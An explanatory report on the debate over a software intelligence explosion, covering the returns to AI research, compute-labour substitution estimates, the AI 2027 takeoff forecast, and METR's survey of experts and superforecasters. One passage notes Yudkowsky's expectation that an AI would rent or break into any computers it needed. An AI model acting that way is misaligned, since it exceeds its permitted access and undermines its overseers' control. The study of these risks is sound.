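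Researcher counts are also crude. Counting only people who publish on language models leaves out useful ideas from elsewhere, such as the shortcut connections between layers that transformers took over from computer vision. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out what they learn from universities. A narrow count can bias r downward, because a small new field usually grows faster than the wider field around it, and if effort seems to have grown faster, the same progress implies lower returns. When Epoch AI used published papers to measure effort on language models, the whole 90% range for r was above 1. The estimate in the middle row of the table, based on one company's staff and compute, is below 1 even before compute stops growing.

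Most studies of software progress give only an average rate of improvement, so researchers have to assume that progress was steady, even though reasoning models may have sped it up. A single efficiency figure also doesn't show how much the gains depend on scale.

Cause and effect may run the other way too. Developers might run more tests on Stockfish because a new approach looks promising, which would make testing seem more productive than it is. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changed the amount of research but couldn't have affected progress in any other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor for Stockfish but didn't find one.

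Even a precise historical value might not apply after automation. Economists developed Jones's equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas Davidson and Houlden start with a 900-fold jump in labour. The equation doesn't limit how much work researchers can do at once, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. But some experiments have to finish before anyone can design the next ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can add, but it has another parameter that nobody has measured.

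### Replacing history with experiments

Epoch AI now argues that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing data, and that experiments are the best way to make further progress. In an experiment, researchers can change one input while holding the others fixed, which no AI company has had reason to do.

The most direct experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. If those with a tenth of the budget did almost as well, progress would depend mainly on labour, and the first row of the OpenAI table would be closer to the truth. If they made almost no progress, an estimate based on researcher counts would be far too high. Randomization would also prevent the bias that arises when promising projects attract more resources.

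Another proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a company with a fixed stock of chips could run many small experiments and trust the results. A third proposal is to separate the gains from better training data from those due to better algorithms. Epoch AI thought an explosion would be less likely if most of the gains came from data, although AI could improve data too, by filtering it or writing new practice problems.

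Testing an idea at the scale of the most advanced models takes as much compute as training one, so only a few companies could do it. A trial that limited researchers' compute would also measure what human researchers do with less, and AI researchers might be better or worse at designing small experiments. Epoch AI itself doubted that experiments would fully settle the question. One reader doubted that they would add much to existing machine-learning research. The reader suggested studying the research tasks that AI would have to automate and the obstacles to automating them, such as how much data AI needs to learn something new.

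Gundlach and colleagues have begun part of this programme with tests on small models, which gave them the control over algorithms that historical studies lack. Their result for the transformer is also a reason not to rely on small experiments, which would have underestimated its value. But they varied the algorithms and the size of the models, not the number of researchers or their budgets, so their results don't provide a value for r. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned computing budgets to AI researchers.

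## Whether AI labour can substitute for computing power

Suppose an AI company replaces its researchers with a million equally good AI researchers but can't get any more chips. In a day they could think of a huge number of improvements to its algorithms. They would have to run experiments to find out which ones work, usually by training models, and that takes chips. Before long, most of the researchers would be waiting for results.

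Someone who expects a software intelligence explosion could reply that the company would progress faster by using its chips far better than before, and that this faster pace would last. But improvements get harder to find, so each one takes more experiments than the last. Once the AI researchers have made their experiments as efficient as possible, a fixed stock of chips produces improvements more and more slowly.

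Many AI researchers share the concern. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, from Forethought, the research group where Davidson now works, reports interviews with researchers about a future with abundant AI labour. Most of them named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said experiments were already waiting for computing power.

### The formula and its ceiling

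Economists often describe this kind of limit with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) is another way to express the elasticity of substitution, σ:

σ = 1/(1−ρ)

When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), so extra labour always raises output, though by less and less. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1, and output has a ceiling if only labour increases.

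If K, L and Y all equal 1 today and the two inputs have equal weight (α = 0.5), Y approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ) as L grows without limit and K stays fixed. This is because ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero. Unlimited labour can therefore at most double the pace of progress if ρ is −1, but can make it up to 32 times as fast if ρ is −0.2.

| ρ | σ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
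|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.05 | 0.95 | 24 | About 1 million |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | No limit |

Raising σ from 0.83 to 0.95 raises the ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up progress more than 30,000-fold, and nobody can measure σ for AI research precisely enough to tell those two values apart. The difference matters much less at first, since a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 24-fold if it is 0.95.

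Raising the weight on compute from one half to two thirds also lowers the ceiling, from 32 to about 8 when ρ is −0.2.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out when AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would cause an explosion. In the notation of Jones's equation, the conditions are:

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × (1−α) > β |
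| Below 1 | β < 0 |

With σ above 1, the condition for an explosion is the familiar one that the returns to software research, r, exceed 1. With σ below 1, β must be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software advances. A fixed staff of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI, which the paper describes as fairly implausible.

### Borrowing a number from factories

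The best-known version of the objection is in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in US manufacturing. It argues that if σ is similar in AI research, a software intelligence explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient.

Epoch AI didn't show its calculation, but a simple one gives a similar answer. If σ is 0.7, even unlimited AI labour can make progress only about five times as fast. Further improvements then get harder to find, and in Jones's equation progress slows to its original pace once software has improved by a factor of 5^r, or about sevenfold if r is 1.2. The same calculation gives 64-fold if ρ is −0.2 and about 17-million-fold if ρ is −0.05.

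Epoch AI also noted that, among the kinds of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest improvement, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how well labour could replace them. Epoch AI's other evidence was that programming libraries and laboratory equipment had automated much of researchers' work without dramatically speeding up science. It admitted that all this evidence was of low quality and that σ might be 1 or higher in AI research, but thought an explosion without new chips was unlikely.

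Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He noted that estimates of ρ for labour and capital range from about −1.2 to −0.15 (σ between 0.45 and 0.87), which implies a ceiling between about 2 and 100. He doubted that any of these estimates applied to AI research.

One problem with applying these studies to an explosion is that they often cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cited a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

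Estimates of σ also depend on the period they cover. Over a year or two, a factory that doubles its workforce but keeps the same machines can't do much with the extra workers. Over decades, people invent methods that suit the new mix, and long-run estimates of σ are closer to 1. Davidson thought that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

These are good reasons to distrust 0.7, but most don't supply a better number. The argument about reorganising also depends on there being a way to do AI research with far fewer experiments, which is what the sceptics doubt.

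Modellers still borrow their value for σ from elsewhere. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) used 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model, with a range from 0 to 0.83. In Tadepalli's model, learning the exact value of σ would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. This result doesn't answer Epoch AI's objection, because σ in that model describes how well one research task can replace another, and the model leaves out computing power for experiments.

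### What four AI companies bought

Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale, who wrote *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, also made the first direct estimate of σ for AI research. They inferred it from how companies responded to prices. If the price of compute halves relative to researchers' wages, a company that minimises its costs will buy 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. When σ is 1, it buys twice as much, so compute's share of its spending stays the same. When σ is lower, that share falls.

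Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. This gave them fewer than 30 observations, each for one company in one year. They assembled four kinds of data:

- **Staff.** A business database supplied headcounts, which include everyone at the company and not just researchers.
- **Wages.** DeepMind's financial statements gave total staff costs up to 2023, and OpenAI's did so from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
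- **The price of compute.** They used the cost of renting the chips that each company was probably using, per operation.
- **Research compute.** Companies don't publish this figure. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's known models and assumed that research used a third as much, the ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

They then estimated σ in two ways. The simpler one treats compute as the input to research. The other uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which is research compute divided by training compute. If training runs get ten times larger, a company needs ten times the research compute to run the same number of these frontier experiments.

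| Data used | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Price of compute adjusted for better algorithms | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two main estimates of σ are 2.58, which is far above 1, and −0.10. σ can't be negative, but −0.10 is well within the margin of error of 0. AI researchers could replace missing compute fairly easily if σ were 2.58, but couldn't replace missing experiments at all if it were 0.

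The results conflict because the price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages, while training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If labour and compute were hard to substitute for each other, cheaper operations should have reduced that share. But companies spent a growing share on frontier experiments even as these became more expensive, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them.

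Whitfill and Wu saw an argument for each version. The data on compute are better, but if compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate so much.

I would put little weight on the estimate of 0. Because research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, every company has the same number of frontier experiments in every year. The data therefore don't show what happens when that number changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio varied. A commenter calculated that their method implied about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI, but OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. If the figures are too low by the same factor everywhere, σ is unaffected, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

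### Whether small experiments are enough

Choosing between the two versions of the study depends on whether machine learning experiments have to grow along with the largest models, which price data can't show. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concluded that if experiments do have to grow, the limited evidence rules out a software intelligence explosion. The group, which included Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, found it unclear whether they do.

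*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team for Epoch AI, reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran some small tests. It found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply scale them up from small versions. The transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, fits this pattern.

On the other side, researchers already use scaling laws to predict how large models will perform from much smaller ones. Davidson expected AI researchers to get better at this and so learn more from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of a company's chips. He also pointed out that the number of frontier experiments the world could run had fallen over the previous decade, because the largest training runs had grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. Algorithms had kept improving anyway. This is strong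 evidence against a σ of 0 but weaker evidence against 0.7, since the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

Abundant labour could also make each experiment more useful. AI researchers could come up with better ideas to test, design the tests more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and speed up all the software. Taking these together, Davidson found a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He added that in the formula the scarcest input limits progress, whereas AI research may have several routes to better AI and needs only one that doesn't depend on huge experiments. He acknowledged that a sceptic could still accept a low ceiling.

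A commenter on Davidson's argument thought the formula gave absurd results when applied to the past. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by only three or four. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs matter equally today, the formula implies that compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%.

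The same commenter imagined a company whose researchers think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's and are no better than its median employee. If that company would make much slower progress, as seems likely, then much faster and better researchers should make much faster progress. Anyone who denies this has to believe that extra ability stops helping at almost exactly the level of today's researchers.

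Davidson found the historical argument compelling against a formula based on compute. The argument is weaker against a formula based on the number of frontier experiments, which has changed far less than compute has. He also thought today's companies were in a different position from the 2012 researchers. He reasoned that both talent and compute must be valuable to these companies, since they pay very high salaries for talent and their researchers still ask for more compute.

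His best guess was that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and he thought the value of 0 assumed in his earlier report with Eth was probably a bit too high. On this view, a shortage of compute would not stop an explosion in its early stages but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without new chips. By the rough calculation above, with r at 1.2, software can improve that much before progress falls back to its original pace only if ρ is above about −0.07. Much of his range is below that value and would rule out such an improvement unless experiments also became more efficient.

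Epoch AI's later argument doesn't depend on a ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) set σ to 1, as Davidson had, and gave compute the two-thirds weight based on OpenAI's research budget. With a fixed stock of chips, this divides every estimate of r by three, which puts all of Epoch AI's central estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden gave labour a weight of one half, so they divided by only two. The choice of weight can therefore change the conclusion about whether progress accelerates, even when σ is the same.

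### If experiments get cheaper too

Another commenter, responding to Whitfill and Wu, questioned whether experiments would stay scarce. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it should also let the company run more experiments on them. If software becomes twice as efficient at both, both inputs double:

dA/dt = δ × A^(1−β) × F(A × K, A × L)^λ

Here F is the substitution formula, and K and L are the amounts of experimentation and labour that the chips could supply with the original software. Doubling both inputs doubles F whatever the value of σ, so F rises in proportion to A. Progress then accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, the same condition as when labour is the only input. If ρ is −0.2 and software becomes 1,000 times more efficient, research input rises 10-fold when only labour benefits and 1,000-fold when labour and experiments benefit equally.

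The argument also affects the estimate of σ. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper, the effective price of compute fell faster than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and companies responded to the fall less strongly than it first appeared. The last row of their table corrects for this by assuming that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, which lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar, but it moves σ from above 1 to below it. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300 if experiments don't get cheaper. The margin of error around 0.89 also includes values above 1.

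The two kinds of efficiency might not improve together, though. Most experiments involve training a model, while AI labour comes from running models already trained, and an idea that helps with one may not help with the other. When σ is below 1, the input that grows more slowly limits progress. So whether AI labour can substitute for compute matters little if the returns to research are high enough for both kinds of efficiency, but a great deal if they are high enough only for labour.

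If a company uses better algorithms to train more capable models on the same chips, it can't run more frontier experiments, because each one still takes as many chips as before. It could instead stop making its best model more capable and find ways to train an equally good one with fewer chips, which would let it run more and more AI researchers of the same quality. The commenter suggested that a company could do this for a while and then assign its enormous AI workforce to superintelligence, but at that point it would again need larger experiments.

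### How much of this goes back to 2008

Hanson argued in 2008 that feedback loops rarely explode, because other factors usually dampen them. The substitution formula quantifies one such factor. For example, with equal weights and a σ of 0.7, unlimited AI labour can speed up research at most about fivefold, however strong the rest of the loop is.

But Hanson expected the loops to be muted mainly because people make the easy improvements first, an effect represented by β in Jones's equation. He was not arguing that AI researchers would run short of chips. He also expected the muted loops to add up to steady exponential growth, whereas research with σ below 1 and a fixed stock of chips keeps slowing down until the company gets more chips.

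Yudkowsky considered hardware even less of a constraint, since he expected an AI to rent or break into any computers it needed. The disagreement over σ is mostly new, because it became important only after deep learning made large experiments a normal part of AI research.

The dispute over how much better AI could choose its experiments goes back to Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a thousandfold gain from fixing scientists' bad habits of thought. Davidson needs a much smaller one, a factor of 10 to 30 in the pace of research. But Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky, that seeing a flaw is different from knowing how to fix it, also applies to Davidson, because someone can know that researchers waste experiments without knowing how to predict which ones will fail.

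## How disputes changed once people argued over parameters

Hanson and Yudkowsky ended their 2008 blog exchange without agreeing on what evidence would settle their dispute. Researchers who use the same equations should find it easier to agree on this, because they can compare their values for each parameter and see which differences matter. In practice, sometimes one of them changes their mind, and sometimes both keep their views but find the number they disagree about. In other cases they end up disagreeing about which model to use, or about a prior, which is what someone believes before seeing the data.

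### Greenblatt and Davidson on r

Before Davidson and Houlden published their forecast, Davidson compared estimates of r, the returns to software research, with Ryan Greenblatt in an online discussion. Greenblatt had based his calculation on language models. Davidson suggested five changes to the calculation and said how each would affect the chance that r is above 1 when AI first automates all of AI research.

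| Issue | Davidson's suggestion | Effect on the chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI | Doubling the efficiency of algorithms is worth about two doublings of AI labour | Higher |
| Duplication parameter, λ | Use about 0.4 | Slightly higher |
| Past experiments | The number of experiments near the scale of the largest models has not grown | Slightly higher |
| Fixed hardware | Researchers can no longer find easy gains by moving to larger systems | Slightly lower |
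| Weight on compute | It may rise above Greenblatt's 0.4 as compute becomes scarce | Slightly lower |

Greenblatt accepted the first point, agreeing that he had counted the benefits of cheaper and faster AI but had not allowed enough for AI becoming more capable. He called this the biggest difference between their estimates, and he raised his probability that a software intelligence explosion is feasible to about 60%.

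They made less progress on λ. In this calculation, a low λ makes an explosion more likely because it lowers the estimate of how much research effort grew in the past. If a company's staff grows tenfold, research effort grows 3.5-fold with λ at 0.55 but only 2.5-fold with λ at 0.4. With the lower λ, the same progress came from less effort, so the returns must have been higher. A low λ would also slow AI researchers less than human ones, since part of the AIs' advantage is speed.

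Greenblatt objected that with λ at 0.4, a thousand average engineers would achieve no more than one engineer working 16 times as fast. He found 0.4 more believable for smaller changes, such as going from 100 engineers to 1,000, and gave 0.55 as his median. He then suspected that he and Davidson meant different things by λ. He was measuring only what is lost when more people work in parallel, while Davidson's figure might also include compute shortages. They did not settle whether this explained their disagreement.

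Davidson also posted his own estimate of r, using the same five adjustments, from 1.4 to 1.2, that he and Houlden later published. Greenblatt said he would make fewer downward adjustments and start higher, because language models seemed to have improved faster than computer vision. He admitted that he was only eyeballing the progress of language models. Computer vision has better data, but its returns may not apply to language models, so Greenblatt and Davidson still didn't know which data to trust.

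The last adjustment, from 1.7 to 1.2, allows for returns getting worse as software approaches its limits. Davidson first calculated a reduction of about 1, which would have put r at 0.7, but halved it without saying why. Halving it put his estimate above the threshold instead of below. Greenblatt would have made a slightly smaller reduction, because he expected returns to fall slowly at first and steeply near the limits, as he thought they had for computer chips.

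One reader was puzzled that Davidson was urging Greenblatt to raise his probability, because the reader thought Davidson's own was about half of Greenblatt's. Davidson explained that he had been discussing only whether progress would accelerate at the start, and that he was more doubtful it would continue for many orders of magnitude. Greenblatt found it hard to isolate their remaining disagreement, but thought it might be about how much weight to give compute.

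### AI 2027's takeoff forecast

AI 2027, a detailed scenario that a small forecasting group published in April 2025, describes AI going from automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explained why they found such a fast takeoff plausible. They divided the takeoff into steps between four milestones, estimated how long each step would take if humans did all the research with a fixed stock of chips, and then estimated how much AI would speed up that research.

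| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Human-only time to the next milestone | Calendar time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5× | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25× | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250× | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000× | | |

A company with a superhuman coder can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all research work. A superintelligent researcher's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher, on a logarithmic scale. Superintelligence meets a similar standard on every cognitive task.

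The speed-up rises during each step. Between the second and third milestones it goes from 25 to 250, averaging about 64, so 19 years of human research take less than four months. The three calendar times in the table add up to nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is about a year, because a long delay in one step adds more time than a quick step saves. The estimates are very uncertain. For the last step, the 80% range for the human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

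Most of the speed-ups are guesses or come from small surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the speed-up from the superhuman AI researcher in three ways. Multiplying the gains from the separate ways AI could help gave a speed-up of 417 times, which seemed too high to them. The second method started with researchers who work 30 times as fast but share the same chips. Informal polls suggested this would make progress about seven times as fast. Allowing for more researchers, better researchers and less variety among them raised the figure to 26. The third method used a survey of five people who had worked at leading AI companies, and gave 24.

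Davidson and Houlden seem to have used the same survey of five people as Kokotajlo and Lifland. Davidson and Houlden lowered its tenfold speed-up to a median of 8, while Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied it by about 2.5, to 25, because they assumed every AI researcher would be as good as the company's best researcher. The two forecasts are less independent than they look, and much of the difference between them comes from how each pair adjusted the same answers.

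Kokotajlo and Lifland also calculated the r that their forecast implied. They assumed that humans would need the equivalent of ten years of research at the 2025 pace to build AI as good as a company's median researcher, and five more to match its best researcher. Going from 10 years to 15 is 0.58 doublings of cumulative effort. If research becomes five times as fast as a result, which is 2.3 doublings, then r is 2.3/0.58, or about 4. If the second stage required ten years of research instead of five, r would be 2.3.

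Kokotajlo and Lifland traced the gap between their estimate of r, 4, and Davidson's, 1.2, to one adjustment. Davidson had doubled r to allow for more capable AI, and they thought this was far too little. He mainly measured how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old system's performance. They thought he should give more weight to how much more compute old algorithms would need to match a new system, which could be an enormous amount. They pointed out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best programs.

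In this case, people clearly found the source of a disagreement. But they acknowledged that their preferred measure is harder to estimate, and said the difference was mainly due to intuition.

### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who writes as titotal also wrote a long critique of the forecasts behind AI 2027. It dealt with when the superhuman coder would arrive, but part of that forecast, like the takeoff forecast, used the idea that AI speeds up the research that improves it.

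titotal ran this part of the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI, which makes no sense for a tool people could simply not use. The forecasters found a coding error. They had meant the speed-up to grow from its small current value in a way that never took it below 1. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the faulty code made research 3.1 times as fast, whereas the intended version made it 1.9 times as fast. Correcting this delayed the superhuman coder by nine months in their median case. They thanked titotal and paid a $500 reward. Nobody had to agree about the future of AI to see that the code was wrong, which is a good argument for publishing it.

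A second objection led to less agreement. The forecast used AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a person. One version assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, even if it starts at a nanosecond. Solomonoff's equation has a similar weakness.

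The forecasters replied that a lower starting point should also mean a slower first doubling, which would delay the predicted date. They kept the curve and said they should have given it more weight. They mainly argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend has to bend upwards eventually. titotal thought an infinite horizon was unreasonable and showed that other curves fit the same few data points. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder could arrive in less than a year, much later, or never. More data may eventually rule out some of these curves, but until then the choice between them depends heavily on a prior.

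The forecasters and titotal also disagreed about when a model is good enough to use. titotal wanted a strong theoretical justification or a successful test against data before anyone based life decisions on a forecast. The forecasters answered that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about much the same thing in 2008, and publishing the code didn't resolve the disagreement.

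### What the AI Futures Model changed

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced the separate forecasts with a single model, the *AI Futures Model*. It includes compute for experiments and lets the supply of compute grow during takeoff. It also gives a central role to research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results. In the model, once AI has automated coding, the shortage of compute for experiments limits what more coding can achieve, so the fastest takeoffs usually depend on AI's research taste improving.

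In the April forecast, each doubling of research speed took about two thirds as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if better taste is the only source of improvement. In the simple model behind r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, so a 20% increase corresponds to an r of about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 makes each doubling 11% shorter than the last.

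In eight months, the group's central estimate went from well above Davidson's to somewhat below it. The comparison makes the new takeoff look slower than it is, because growing compute and better coding also speed it up. The uncertainty also remains wide. Taste alone makes the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the April forecast.

Most of the change came from a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The AI Futures Project based it on how fast AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. The new estimate uses more evidence than the earlier guess of five years, but it assumes research taste will improve like the abilities people have already measured. In January 2026 the group corrected its comparison of the two forecasts, which made takeoff in the new forecast slightly slower again.

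The forecasters adjusted the model's results using their own judgment. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 43% chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence in less than three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research and production, the wider economy, and a possible switch to research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo wrote that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about parameter values, and that he expected little new evidence either way within a year.

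The story also did not come from the April numbers. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the group had finished the takeoff forecast fairly late, and that making takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant a lot of rewriting. The forecast helped them space out the milestones, but it was mostly an explanation of what they already believed. Refuting one of its numbers might therefore have changed the forecast without changing the scenario or the beliefs behind it.

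### Rough guesses in a formal model

The commenter who found Davidson and Houlden's estimates too crude for such a formal paper cited the estimate that better data could make learning between 3 and 300 times as efficient as it is in humans. The paper uses this range to estimate how far software could improve. The commenter asked why the upper figure wasn't three thousand or three million, since known physical limits hardly rule those out. Readers who saw 40 pages of equations and simulations might assume the result had strong evidence behind it.

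Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that the paper was long because he had tried to estimate each input from several angles. He agreed that the distance to the limits of software was especially uncertain, and said that for some of the possible gains he had simply asked people with relevant expertise to guess. In response to the complaint about overconfidence, he conceded that the range should have been wider, which would have made very large explosions more likely.

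He also agreed to add warnings about guesswork and to remove the word "exactly" from the paper's statement that it forecasts how big an explosion would be. Reviewers had persuaded him to cut similar warnings from an earlier draft because they thought he had too many. But he defended the simulation, arguing that it helped him understand the consequences of his own assumptions and let other people try theirs.

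The paper gives about a 20% chance that ten or more years of progress would fit into one year. Another reader raised this to about 60% by removing the limits on software, and got about the same result by keeping the limits but setting r to 3.6, the top of its range. Ten years of progress in one therefore requires both a high enough r and distant enough limits. If each has about a 60% chance, both hold about 36% of the time, and progress that slows well before the limit lowers this further. Anyone who disagrees with the 20% can now say which of the two guesses they would change.

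Being able to trace a result to two guesses doesn't make the guesses any better. Davidson and the commenter agreed about the wording and about which input was weakest, but Davidson suspected that they still disagreed a lot about how much the analysis had to offer. Their remaining disagreement was about how far an expert's guess should move readers from their own priors, which no parameter in the model represents.

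### METR's pilot study

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, tried to find the source of such disagreements more systematically. With the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. It asked them for the probability that the pace of progress would triple, with effective compute growing by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

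The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Participants then estimated the probability again, assuming that AI had reached various levels of research ability by 2027.

| Supposed result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The difference fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. This suggests that the groups differed mainly over how soon AI could do such work. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people on a set of day-long research tasks, since many participants already expected this by 2027.

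The result is promising but fragile. Almost all the movement came from the superforecasters. Taken at face value, the experts' medians imply that learning of a major advance in AI research ability would barely change their forecast, which is odd. With only eight experts, one or two unusual answers could produce this, and METR warned that participants sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. The groups came closer because METR changed the hypothetical, so the figures don't show whether they would have persuaded each other by talking.

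The surveyed experts and the superforecasters disagreed more about what would happen if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about what faster AI progress would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to suppose that AI progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI would match people across most kinds of work, and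 expected huge changes in energy use to follow. The superforecasters were divided on whether AI would become that capable, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extreme effects even if it did.

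## What the models count as progress, and how long each cycle takes

Greenblatt and Davidson accepted the same equation but disagreed about which numbers to put into it. In 2026, several papers questioned the equation itself, specifically what the software level, A, measures and how long an improvement takes to help produce the next one.

The question of what A measures goes back to 2008, when Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had modelled more workers but not better minds. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to come mainly from better minds, which a model that only adds workers leaves out.

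### More researchers or better ones

Ord makes much the same objection to recent models. In the usual derivation of r, A stands for how much research a chip can do, so doubling A doubles AI labour. If A rises a thousandfold, a company that could run a million AI researchers can run a billion, but none of them is any smarter. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and points out that nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

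He sees the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter and would presumably do some of both. The bound holds if more copies can keep making discoveries, but if some discoveries need a better researcher, progress could stall earlier than the equation implies.

Chan and colleagues tried to cover both kinds of progress by considering two cases. In one, every improvement makes AI cheaper to run, so the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. In the other, every improvement makes training more efficient, so a company uses the same chips to train smarter AI. They then assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, and admit that this is "potentially questionable". With that assumption, the two cases have the same equation:

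growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant. For λ and β, they averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research, which gave 1.40 and 1.01. The exponent is therefore 0.39, and the rest of the calculation takes three steps:

1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.
2. For progress to become ten times as fast, the growth rate has to double 3.32 times. Each doubling of A provides 0.39 of a doubling in the growth rate, so this takes 3.32/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings of A.
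3. Better software has recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, nine doublings take about 17 months.

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 17-month figure depends heavily on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, but Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ can't be above 1. If r stays the same but λ is 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden used, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and progress takes about three years to become ten times as fast.

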